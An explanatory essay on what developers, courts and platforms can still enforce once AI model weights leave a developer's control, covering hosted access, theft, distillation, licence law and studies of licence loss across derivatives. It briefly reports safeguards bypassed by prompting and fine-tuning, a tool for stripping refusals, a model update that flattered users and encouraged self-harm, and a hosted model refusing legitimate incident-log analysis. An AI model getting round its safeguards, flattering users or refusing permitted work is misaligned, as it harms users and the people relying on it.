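# What can still be enforced once an AI model has been copied outside its developer's control

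## What control is lost when a model's weights are copied

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquires in training. When someone sends a language model a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers of weights, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Everything the model learned in training, from grammar and chemistry to declining certain requests, is in the weights, which are stored as a file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying one takes only a download and some disk space.

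Anyone who has a model's weights and enough hardware can run it, whether or not the organisation that trained it (the original developer) agrees. An uncontrolled copy is one on hardware that the original developer can neither reach nor observe. Developers, platforms, courts and regulators can still act once such copies exist, through means such as licences, lawsuits, takedowns, technical locks and statutory duties, but each of these works on only some copies.

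The hardware needed to run a copied model depends mostly on its number of weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes. Compression to half a byte per weight reduces that to roughly 14 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold in memory. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, was running Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop by early November 2026. A model with a trillion weights needs about 500 gigabytes even with the same compression, so its holder must own or rent a server with several specialised chips.

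Developers choose how much access to give to their models. Bengio and colleagues arrange the choices on a scale that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. With hosted access, in the middle of the scale, the user sends a request to the operator's servers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. People often call open-weight models "open source", which can mislead because some of them, Meta's Llama models for instance, come with restrictive licence terms and without the code that trained them.

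### What an operator can do with a hosted model

The operator of a hosted model can monitor what users ask of it, refuse some requests, change the model or its filters for everyone at once, and switch it off. Anthropic used most of these powers within three weeks in June 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt around them. Anthropic then trained another classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes those requests to an older model, according to its report *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for everyone from 12 June, when a US export-control order arrived, until 1 July. The shutdown also covered access through other companies' clouds. Amazon's cloud unit said that Anthropic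 had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

These powers are imprecise. The order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut out everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than before. The powers can fail too, since customers who may fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own data, which changes its weights) can override its safeguards that way. Still, an operator who learns of a flaw in the safeguards can fix it for every user on the same day.

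*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Its gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a website that stores models for download. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have replaced the copies they had already downloaded.

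Requests to a copy outside the developer's control do not pass through the developer's servers, so the developer has no logs to read and no account to close. Filters that run beside the model are separate software, which the holder can leave out. The copy keeps any refusals trained into the weights, but further training can remove them. The holder decides whether to install any patch, and the developer cannot shut the copy down remotely.

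Some indirect signals remain. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers look at patterns of abuse on comparable hosted systems, scan the modified versions that people post publicly, and share incident warnings with one another. It concedes that these methods do not fully replace the monitoring that is lost. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, wrote the framework jointly with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, which has a direct interest in such methods working.

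Whoever holds a copy of a model gains the control its developer loses, and may put it to good use. After an intrusion into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted a model to analyse the attack logs. Anthropic's hosted models refused, according to *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026). Hugging Face then ran Z.AI's GLM 5.2 on its own infrastructure, so neither the attacker's data nor the credentials mentioned in it left the company's environment, according to a passage quoted from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Z.AI had no means of blocking that analysis, and would have had no means of blocking an attacker who ran the same model.

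### How copies get out

In an open release, the developer deliberately posts the weights, usually with a licence, and anyone may take them. Some developers release in stages. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access through its own servers, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging gives the developer time to find faults while it can still act on them, but it does not preserve any control once the weights are published.

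A developer can also supply the file to a licensee, such as a cloud company or a large customer that wants to run the model on its own machines. The developer then knows who has the copy and can write duties of secrecy, audit and deletion into the contract. Its control depends on the licensee's conduct and security, but it can enforce the contract against a known party.

Weights can be copied without the developer's consent through a leak, when an employee or authorised recipient passes the file on, or a theft, when an outsider breaks in and takes it. Bengio and colleagues consider theft a serious prospect because closed models are on average more capable than open ones, which makes them targets for attackers ranging from amateur hackers to states. They cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. They report no confirmed, publicly documented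 theft of model weights as of December 2025, but this is limited reassurance because a theft that nobody noticed, or that a company kept quiet, would not appear in the public record.

The copied file is the same whether the developer released it or someone stole it, but the legal position of the people who have it differs, and often so does the developer's preparation. A developer planning an open release can test the model on the assumption that strangers will modify it, while one planning to keep its model hosted may rely on protections outside the weights. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, would stay on its servers if someone took only the weights.

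Distillation differs from copying weights, although press reports often call both theft. Someone who distils a model sends it many requests, collects the answers, and trains a new model to imitate them. The new model has its own weights, and no part of the original file is copied. Reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, are especially useful for this. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's "compaction" process. According to the security company Xint, the flaw let researchers move such traces between models and could have made it cheaper to build a rival by distillation.

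The difference between distilling a hosted model and copying its weights matters for enforcement because distillation has to go through the operator's service, where the operator can interfere with it. Hawley reports in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that Fable 5 reroutes some distillation requests to an older model. Someone who copies weights needs no further contact with the developer once they have the copy. A distiller also ends up with a file that the original developer cannot reach, but proving where a distilled model came from is a different task from proving that one file derives from another.

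### A model that changes hands three times

Suppose a developer releases a model on a hub under a licence with use restrictions (terms that forbid using it for certain purposes). Company A downloads the model, fine-tunes it for its own field and uploads the result. This makes A a downstream modifier and its model a derivative (a model made from another model's weights). An anonymous user, B, downloads A's version, removes the licence and the notices of the model's origin, and uploads it again under a new name. Hospital C finds B's version, likes its performance and starts using it, which makes C a deployer (an organisation that uses a model in its own work or services).

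If the developer then discovers a dangerous fault and takes the original down, the copies at A, B and C keep working as before. A will probably hear of the fault, since it knows which model it built on, but C may never hear of it because the package it downloaded doesn't mention the developer.

Both of the broad surveys published in 2026 treat the open release of a model's weights as irreversible. Bengio and colleagues write that once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall every copy. Tse and colleagues call open releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Their framework therefore has no recall procedure for a model that its developer finds, after release, to belong in the highest risk class, where release would have been unacceptable. It points instead to responses by the wider ecosystem. For the same reason,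 they want developers to set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities before an open release than before a hosted one.

Takedowns still have some effect. Bengio and colleagues say in the same passage that when a hub removes a model, some people will have difficulty finding a copy, and that this is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Motivated ones can still get the model if anyone has rehosted it or kept a copy. The claim is plausible, but neither document gives a figure for how many people a removal deters, and that number must depend on how widely the model has already spread. A takedown an hour after release might remove most of the available copies, but after millions of downloads it mainly affects people who have not yet looked for one.

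Copying is "irreversible" only in the sense that nobody can get *every* copy back, or know that they have. Individual copies can still be deleted. Hospital C, for example, can delete its copy, and very likely will if a court or regulator with power over it orders it to.

### The copy, its holder, and those the holder depends on

That suggests asking, of any proposed means of enforcement, what it acts on. There are three possible targets.

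A developer can try to build measures into the weights before they leave its control, such as a safeguard that resists removal, a hidden signal in the model's outputs, or a fingerprint that shows which model a derivative came from. These measures need nobody's cooperation afterwards, and they are the only ones that might still work when the file is passed from one person to another. They have to survive whatever those people do to the weights.

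Enforcement can also target the person or organisation that holds the copy, through licences, trade secret claims, statutory duties and most court orders. These require an identifiable defendant within a court's reach and evidence connecting that defendant to the model. Company A and C each have a name and an address, but B is known only by a username.

The third is the intermediaries that holders depend on: the hub that stores B's upload, the cloud company that rents out the chips, and the firms that sell access to the finished service. Tse and colleagues conclude that distribution platforms and downstream deployers are the main remaining points of control after release, because only someone who mediates access can check customers and monitor use. A holder can run a model that fits on a laptop without the cloud, but for a model that needs a rack of servers, all but the richest holders are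 likely to rely on a provider that keeps records and can close their accounts. The expertise needed to modify a large model is less of a barrier than it seems, because one capable team can remove the safeguards and post the result for people who couldn't have done it themselves.

Most measures that can work on holders and intermediaries rely on compliant institutions, which are organisations that others can identify, that have something to lose, and that intend to obey the law. Company A, Hospital C, the hub and the cloud provider all fit this description. They answer letters, and a fine or the loss of a licence to operate would hurt them, so a rule can change what they do without anyone seizing a server. They also keep records that others can use to reconstruct where a model came from. B need not answer letters or keep records, and finding B may cost more than a court could recover.

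A reasonable objection is that this concentrates enforcement on the people least likely to do deliberate harm. A criminal group with its own hardware can ignore a hub's terms of service. But copied models can also become unsafe by accident. Tse and colleagues point to evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. Company A may have done this to its own model without noticing, and if so, Hospital C is now using the weakened model on its patients. Both would presumably want to know, and would act if told.

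It is less clear who that someone should be. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently in several countries, which makes it harder to say who is accountable for a harm. Bengio and colleagues also find it unclear who should answer when people modify an open-weight model for harmful purposes, and Tse and colleagues leave the question open. In the example, the developer wrote the restrictions, A changed the model, B removed the notices, and C chose to use a file of unknown origin in a hospital. All four contributed to the outcome, but nobody can find B, who broke the chain of information.

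## Whether a court would enforce a model licence

The developer in that example released its model under a licence that forbids certain uses. Suppose those uses include giving medical advice and interpreting medical results, as in the 2022 licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Hospital C is then breaking a term it has never seen, and the developer may want a court to stop it.

Software companies enforce their licences through copyright. They own their code, so copying it without the permission a licence gives is infringement. Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that a model developer probably owns nothing comparable in its weights, and that most of the terms it attaches to them would be hard to enforce in an American court. How hard depends a good deal on what the term forbids and who broke it.

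### What is in a model licence

Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) has most of the usual parts of a restrictive licence. It begins with a grant that lets the licensee use, copy, modify and distribute the model worldwide without charge, under whatever "intellectual property or other rights" Meta has in it. The licensee accepts by clicking a button, or by using or distributing any part of the material.

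Anyone who passes on Llama 4 or a derivative must include the agreement, keep a copyright notice and display the words "Built with Llama". If they use Llama or its outputs to train another model and distribute it, that model's name must start with "Llama". A separate acceptable use policy sets out what users may not do. The copy held by AboutCode, which keeps a database of licence texts, lists spam, impersonation, fake reviews and failure to tell users about known dangers. In the same policy, Meta withholds rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU. A company needs a separate licence, which Meta can refuse, if it had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 4's release, but not if it passed that threshold later.

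Licence terms also change between versions. Mitchell (2024), in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, compared two of Meta's licences line by line and found that the newer one no longer banned using Llama to improve other language models. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* still listed a similar ban among Llama's terms in 2026.

If a licensee breaks any term, Meta may terminate the agreement, and the licensee must then delete the model and stop using it. Termination withdraws Meta's permission but leaves the file intact, so its effect depends on whether the licensee needed permission. A former licensee who keeps copying the weights infringes Meta's copyright, if Meta has one. Otherwise, Meta has only the promise to delete, which it can enforce only against someone who made it. The agreement does not list the duty to delete among the clauses that survive termination, but a court would probably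 still read it as taking effect on termination.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, added conditions to the MIT licence, a permissive software licence. The paragraph it added for Kimi K2 in 2025 requires any product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name, according to AboutCode's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. The stricter terms for Kimi K3, from July 2026, require a separate agreement for anyone with over $20 million in annual revenue who wants to resell the model as a cloud service. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* notes that almost every cloud platform that resells models already earns more than that.

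Custom clauses like these are hard to apply. Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked whether training a model on a dataset cleaned with Kimi K2 counts as using Kimi for that model, and how to count monthly users when licensees may sublicense. A court would have to settle such questions before finding a breach, and courts often interpret ambiguous wording against the party that wrote it.

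A permissive licence avoids most of this. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under the Apache 2.0 licence in August 2026. Apache 2.0 lets people use the model for any purpose and there is no use policy, so Meta has no licence claim against someone who uses it to write spam. Those who redistribute the model must include the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files they changed. The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW 1.1, published in May 2026 specifically for models, is similarly permissive. It covers copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights together, and a recipient who sues over alleged infringement by the model loses the rights it grants.

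Permissive licences still work if nobody owns the weights, because recipients could use the weights without permission anyway. Restrictive licences depend much more on the licensor having a right to withhold permission. They are common. TechTarget reports that Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk looked at 40 models with available weights in May 2026 and put half of them in a category whose licences may restrict use.

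### Whether anyone owns the weights

US copyright protects original expression by a human author. It does not protect a procedure, system or method of operation, however it is described. Both rules make it hard to claim copyright in a model's weights.

A model's weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them automatically until the model predicts better. People choose the data and the training method, but nobody chooses the billions of individual weights. In its 2023 guidance on AI-generated works, the US Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, which do not make the person who gives them the author of the result. Henderson and Lemley think a developer's choices in training are at least as remote from the final weights as a prompt is from a picture.

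The weights are also functional, because they determine how a computer turns an input into an output. The developer's best comparison is probably with object code, the ones and zeros that a processor runs. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), an appeals court protected object code even though people cannot readily read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of source code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no such human original. This seems right for most of training. It is a little less clear for the last stages, in which staff may write example answers, but a developer would still have to show that the copied weights contain the expression in those answers.

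Two other routes look no better. A developer could call the weights a compilation of its training data, but the US has no separate database right, and filtering a crawl of the public web may not be creative enough for copyright. The argument would also help the authors who are suing AI companies, since it implies that models contain the works they were trained on. The developer could instead rely on copyright in the software that runs the model. That software may well qualify, but a user can run the same weights with someone else's program.

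Some people in the industry agree that there is nothing to own. Michael Dolan, who heads legal programmes at the Linux Foundation, told TechTarget that a weights file is "basically data at that point". Meta took the opposite position when copies of its first Llama model spread in 2023. In a takedown notice to the code-hosting site GitHub, Meta (2023) declared under penalty of perjury that it acted for the owner of an exclusive right. No court ruled on that claim. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta stopped sending takedown notices as copies multiplied and recipients began to contest them.

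### When breaking a term is infringement

Even if a court found copyright in the weights, breaking the licence would not always infringe it. American courts separate conditions, which limit the permission, from covenants, which are promises the licensee makes in return. Someone who copies in breach of a condition infringes because they have no permission to copy, while breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract.

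*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) concerned software for controlling model railways. Its licence let anyone copy and modify the files if they kept the author's credits and described their changes. Katzer's company used the files without meeting these terms, which the Federal Circuit held were conditions enforceable under copyright law. Two years later, in *MDY v. Blizzard*, the Ninth Circuit considered a ban on bots in the terms of the game *World of Warcraft* and held that using a bot broke a promise but did not infringe copyright. Breaking a licence term can infringe copyright only if the term is connected to a right that copyright gives, such as the right to copy or distribute.

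Meta's 700-million-user clause would probably pass that test. A company above the threshold is "not authorized to exercise any of the rights" in the agreement, so its copying is unlicensed from the start. Meta's duty to keep notices also resembles the terms in *Jacobsen*, because it applies to people who distribute copies, although Meta wrote "you must" where the licence in *Jacobsen* used "provided that". The Kimi K2 branding duty is harder to classify, because the MIT licence grants permission "subject to the following conditions", but Moonshot AI put the branding paragraph at the end, after the warranty disclaimer.

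Even if copyright protects model weights, it gives developers the least help in enforcing the acceptable use policy, which they wrote to prevent harm. A person who uses Llama to impersonate someone makes no more copies of the weights than an honest user does, so under *MDY* the ban on impersonation is probably only a contractual promise, not a condition of the copyright licence. Better drafting might not help, because the forbidden act would still have no connection to copyright.

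### Who has agreed to the terms

That leaves contract law, which requires an agreement. Courts generally enforce "clickwrap" terms, which the user must click to accept. They generally refuse to enforce "browsewrap" terms, which are posted somewhere on a site and treat use as consent. Courts judge case by case when a page puts a notice of the terms beside the sign-in button. Meta and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, ask users to click to accept on their official download pages. Someone who downloaded Llama from Meta's page has very likely made a contract.

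Someone who got the model from another source may never have agreed to its licence. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, and that a contract binds only the people who made it. Copyright, unlike a contract, also applies to people who agreed to nothing. Meta tries to bind such users by treating any use of the model as acceptance, but a user who never saw the agreement can hardly have accepted it. Courts have occasionally enforced restrictions against the next holder of a physical object or a piece of software, but they are reluctant to, and a model's developer may have no property to attach the restriction to.

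The result could be different if the holder of a copy knows the developer's terms. If the developer sends its terms to someone who already has a copy, and that person keeps using it, the developer can argue that this is acceptance. The holder can reasonably reply that a contract normally requires each side to give something, and that if nobody owns the weights, the developer is offering permission the holder does not need.

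### When copyright law overrides the contract

A US court may be unable to enforce a valid contract because of copyright law. Contract law is state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides, or preempts, state-law claims that amount to copyright claims under another name. This can happen even when the material has no copyright protection, because Congress deliberately left some material free to use. Courts usually ask whether the claim requires proof of something extra that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim, and they disagree on whether a contractual promise is enough.

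In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold a telephone directory on CD-ROM under a licence that forbade commercial use. Zeidenberg bought a copy and put the listings online. The Seventh Circuit enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract affects only its parties and so is not equivalent to copyright, which binds everyone. A model developer would want to rely on this precedent because the listings were also valuable, expensive to compile and not protected by copyright.

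The Second Circuit reached the opposite result in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It did not own the lyrics, but its terms of service forbade copying the transcriptions, and it accused Google of displaying them in search results. The court held that copyright law preempted the contract claim because Genius was trying to control reproduction. Henderson and Lemley say the facts are almost the same when a developer forbids training on its model's outputs.

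In a third case, *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup of a federal trial court in California applied a broader test, which asks whether the state-law claim obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Bright Data collected public posts from the social network X and sold them. X sued under its terms of service, although its users owned the posts. Alsup held that X was trying to create "its own private copyright system". He reasoned that enforcing its terms would take away the public's right to fair use and restrict material that copyright law leaves open. He distinguished these mass terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies. Other courts do not have to follow him, but his reasoning would apply to many model licences.

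Meta requires licensees to bring disputes in California, where federal appeals go to the Ninth Circuit. Henderson and Lemley say that this court "perhaps" rejects the *ProCD* approach, so the outcome is hard to predict.

They expect the type of term to matter:

- Bans on building competing models are the weakest, because they restrict copying and adaptation directly and also raise competition concerns.
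- Bans on commercial use are somewhat stronger. They resemble a demand for payment, which courts often enforce, and the licence in *ProCD* had one.
- Bans on harmful uses have the best chance. A ban on impersonation protects privacy and reputation, which are not copyright's business, although a court that adopted Alsup's approach might still strike some of them down.

In *Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group* (2004), the Eleventh Circuit held that copyright law did not preempt a claim over the taking of ideas, because ideas fall outside the subject matter of copyright. A developer could argue that weights also fall outside it, so copyright law should not preempt contracts about them. The developer would then be arguing, at least as a fallback, that its own copyright notice is meaningless. Henderson and Lemley think *Dunlap* conflicts with the statute but admit that some courts might follow it.

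### What a developer could win

A developer with a valid copyright claim could ask for damages and an injunction, a court order to stop using and distributing the model. In the US, it would usually have to apply for registration before suing over an American work, so the Copyright Office would consider the question of human authorship before a court did. A refusal would not block the lawsuit, but it would not help the developer's case. If the developer had registered in time, it could claim up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement without proving its loss. A model probably counts as one work, so that maximum is far less than the cost of training a leading model.

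Contract damages are meant to put the developer where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. For a breach of Moonshot's reselling clause, a court can estimate the fee that the reseller avoided. Damages for breaking a ban on impersonation are much harder to estimate, because the developer gave the model away and so lost no sale, and the main victim is the person impersonated. Llama 4's licence does not set a fixed sum for a breach. The developer would do better to ask the court to order the defendant to stop and to delete its copies, on the ground that money would not repair the harm. A judge has discretion over whether to grant such an order, and it would bind only the defendant and people acting with it, not others who have copies.

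### Replies to the mirage argument

Henderson and Lemley accept that a narrow ban on harmful use might hold against a user who really agreed to it, especially in a court that follows *ProCD*. They see some benefit in this, since a private contract can restrict some hateful or false speech that the US Constitution stops legislators from banning. Overall, though, they would rather have legislators decide by statute which uses of AI to prohibit than leave it to companies. California already requires some developers to include certain duties in their licences.

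Their argument is also mostly about American law. Under section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a computer-generated work can have copyright without a human author in the usual sense. The law treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create the work as its author, and an AI developer fits that description fairly well. The developer would still have to show that weights are an original literary work, and the government has consulted on abolishing the rule. Even so, the lack of a human author, a serious problem in the US, may be less serious in Britain.

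In the EU, a developer would probably struggle to establish that it owns a model's weights. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who doubt that EU copyright covers weights. The EU has a separate right for databases, but it protects investment in collecting existing material, and developers generate weights rather than collect them. Only makers based in the EU can claim this right, so Mistral in Paris could at least try to use it, but Moonshot could not.

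In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered a website that had collected flight data from Ryanair against the airline's terms. It held that if a database has no protection under the EU's database directive, the directive does not stop its maker from limiting use by contract, subject to national law. This is nearly the opposite of the ruling in *Genius*. Neither the EU nor the UK has a general equivalent of US preemption, although some statutes cancel particular contract terms, such as some bans on studying how a program works. A developer that chose English or Irish law for its licence might therefore do better on this point than one that chose California law, as Meta did, but it would still need an agreement with the person it sued.

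In practice, though, companies often follow licence terms that no court has tested. In *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), the law firm Cooley tells businesses that the licence is often the first legal issue with an open-weight model, ahead of copyright and regulation. It advises them to check that the licence permits their planned use and to look into the history of any model that came through an intermediary. Henderson and Lemley accept that a corporate user may comply to avoid a lawsuit it would probably win, and they have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms.

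Meta appears to have got results with a legal notice. It had one sent to Heretic, a free software project for removing refusals from language models, which then took down all its Llama derivatives, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a repost from Reddit. Meta's exact claims were not fully public, according to AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project*, so it is hard to say whether they were legally sound. The notice worked on a project that could be found and that chose to comply.

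The same pressure falls on people the developer might not want to deter. Henderson and Lemley point out that the terms of Llama 3.2 forbid removing its safety measures and make no exception for good-faith research. This clause may deter a careful safety researcher from using the model without deterring a fraudster.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had gone to court for money or an injunction over such terms. No developer appears to have sued over an open-weight licence by early December 2026 either, although a private arbitration or an early settlement might leave no public trace. The reason may be that many developers trained their models on scraped websites whose terms forbade it. A developer that persuaded a court to enforce its own terms strictly would be helping those websites to sue it. The cost of a lawsuit does not really explain the lack of cases,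 given the size of the companies. Stable Diffusion's licences forbid harassment, but people openly used modified versions of the model to make sexual images of others without consent. San Francisco's city attorney, rather than a developer, sued the operators of some of the websites involved, and a public prosecutor does not need a model licence to do that.

### Company A, user B and Hospital C

If Company A clicked to accept the licence, the developer has a contract with a known business. If A then sells medical advice from its fine-tuned model, the developer could terminate the licence and ask a court to make A stop. The developer would have a fair chance of succeeding in a court that follows *ProCD*, but its chances in California are uncertain. A may well comply after receiving a letter, since it probably wants to use the developer's next model too.

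User B took A's version from the hub, perhaps without clicking to accept the terms. B could normally plead ignorance of them, but B deleted them before uploading the model again, which suggests that B had seen them. If copyright protects the weights, distributing them without the required notices also looks much like the conduct in *Jacobsen*. The developer has a reasonable legal case against B, but knows B only by a username.

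Hospital C never agreed to the licence terms, so the contract does not bind it. The developer's claim therefore depends on copyright. Even if the developer owns copyright in the weights, an American court following *MDY* might treat the ban on medical use as a promise that C never made. The developer would do better to argue that C has no licence at all, because B had no right to pass the model on without the terms. If that argument succeeded, C would have to stop using the model or reach a deal with the developer, since copying without permission infringes US copyright even when the copier is innocent. If nobody owns copyright in the weights, the licence does not stop C from using the model. In England, section 9(3) gives the developer a somewhat better chance of showing that it owns a copyright.

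C's lawyers may tell it to stop using the model anyway, since few hospitals want to defend using a file whose licence someone has removed. Henderson and Lemley might regret that outcome, because they consider blanket bans on medical diagnosis arguably harmful to society. But C can consider the licence only once it learns that there was one, and the developer must first find out that C is running its model under another name.

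## How licence terms fade as models are modified and shared again

Hospital C never saw the developer's licence because user B deleted it. Terms can also be lost by accident. A model's weights don't contain its licence terms, which are stored alongside them on the hub in a licence file, in the model card (the page that describes the model) or in a licence field at the top of that card. When Company A fine-tunes the model, the new weights keep most of the old abilities, but A has to supply the new model's card itself. The new model will work just as well if A leaves out the licence.

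Some licences deal with this by making every redistributor repeat the terms. One of DeepSeek's model licences, recorded in AboutCode's ScanCode LicenseDB, requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to put the use restrictions into their own agreement with the next recipient. If one person forgets, the restrictions may not reach later recipients. People also copy terms wrongly. The licence file of one derivative on Hugging Face credited DeepSeek until a one-line correction, linzhao-amd's *Update LICENSE*, changed the name to Zhipu AI, a different company.

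*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared derivatives on Hugging Face with the models they came from. The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, mostly to less restrictive terms. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, yet when derivatives of Gemma models changed licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT. Derivatives' model cards were on average about half as long as their parents', and about 30% contained phrases such as "automatically generated", probably because fine-tuning software had written them.

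### How quickly the evidence disappears

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how licence terms fade over many generations of models. In October 2025 they collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face. To trace each model to its parent, their software read the base-model fields that uploaders fill in, then searched the model cards for phrases like "fine-tuned from" and the repository names for endings that mark compressed versions. It found 1,033,781 links between a model and its parent. On a sample of 417 repositories, about 94% of the links matched those that GPT-5 found in the same records. The software wrongly assigned a parent to roughly three in ten models that had none.

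A second program looked for use restrictions in the licences by searching for prohibitions such as "must not" near words for harms such as surveillance or malware, and for the names of known restrictive licences. If a repository named a standard licence without including its text, the program used the standard text. Xu and colleagues tested the program on 200 licences labelled by a person and by GPT-5. It found 81 of the 89 that restricted use, and wrongly flagged three of the other 111.

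They then calculated retention, which is the share of a restricted model's descendants that still show a use restriction. It halved about every 1.31 steps, where one step is one act of modification, such as fine-tuning or compression. For a descendant *h* steps from the original, the fitted curve is:

retention = 2^(−*h*/1.31)

The exponent is −0.76 after one step, so retention is about 59%. Retention falls to about 20% after three steps and 2.5% after seven. The curve fits the data closely, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit).

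Retention does not distinguish a derivative with no licence from one with a permissive licence, although a reader can at least get an answer, possibly a wrong one, from the permissive licence. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured the auditable share, which is the share of descendants whose public records support some conclusion about which terms apply. They traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 restricted models that had no parents, following each line for up to ten steps. A descendant was not auditable if it or any of its ancestors had no recognisable licence, or if it merged models with conflicting terms and the records did not resolve the conflict.

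Only 38% of descendants were auditable after one step and 9% after seven, though the share sometimes rose above half between the second and fourth steps. Xu and colleagues call the point where the share first falls to 20% or below the "governance horizon", and they put it at seven steps. The 20% threshold is a choice, but a 10% threshold also gives seven steps and a 30% threshold gives six. A 40% threshold gives one step.

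The auditable share after one step is lower than the retention figure because retention counts every pairing of an original with a descendant, while the audit counts each descendant once. The audit is lenient in one respect, since a derivative can count as auditable even if it carries a permissive licence in place of the original's restrictive one.

All these figures measure only whether a restriction is still visible. As Xu and colleagues point out, a legal obligation does not end after seven steps, and a restriction that is still displayed may be unenforceable. A missing restriction also does not show that anyone misused the model. The lineages depend on what uploaders disclose. B removed every mention of its upload's origin, so the study would probably not have recognised it as a descendant. The real loss is therefore likely to be greater than the measured loss.

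Xu and colleagues compared this with Python software, where packages depend on other people's packages. They started with packages under the GPL, a licence that requires derivatives to keep the same terms, and scored the licences of the packages that depended on them, from 1 for the GPL down to 0 for permissive licences. The average score fell to 0.53 after one step of dependency and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three.

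Their explanation is that a Python package lists its dependencies in a form that software can read. Anyone can use the list to find the original package and its licence, and deleting an entry would usually break the installation. A fine-tuned model works without any such reference to its parent. This explanation seems right, but the comparison is not a fair test of it, because Xu and colleagues left out Python packages with no identifiable licence, whereas missing licences cause much of the loss on Hugging Face.

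### When a model goes into an application

Many models end up inside other people's software. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for Python code that loads any of 9,112 popular models, excluding code that only mentions a model in a comment. Of the 362,424 pairings of a model with a project, 128,568 (35.5%) had conflicting licences. Almost all of the projects with conflicts had dropped restrictive clauses by using a permissive licence. In 85% of the conflicts, the clauses came from a licence written specifically for AI models.

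The 35.5% rate depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues read AI licences as requiring an application to include the model's terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence. When they used the European Commission's compatibility table, which was designed for ordinary software, the rate was only 3.2%. They consider the table inadequate because it omits use restrictions. But a project's permissive licence may apply only to its own code, and a program that fetches a model from Hugging Face when it runs need not contain a copy of the weights. The 35.5% rate measures how often a project's licence omits the model's restrictions, and some of those omissions may be lawful.

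Permissive licences also get lost, even though they require anyone who redistributes the work to keep the licence text and any copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD and found that 95.8% lacked the licence text. Only 132 models, or 3.2%, had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74% of the permissively licensed applications built on such models. Big organisations did no better, as only seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent ones had both.

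The design of the hubs may explain some of the difference. GitHub users usually add a separate licence file, while Hugging Face users mostly just name the licence in the model card. People who reuse a model cannot pass on a notice that its developer never supplied. But even when a model included both the licence text and a notice, the notice was preserved in only 121 of 2,104 links from models to applications.

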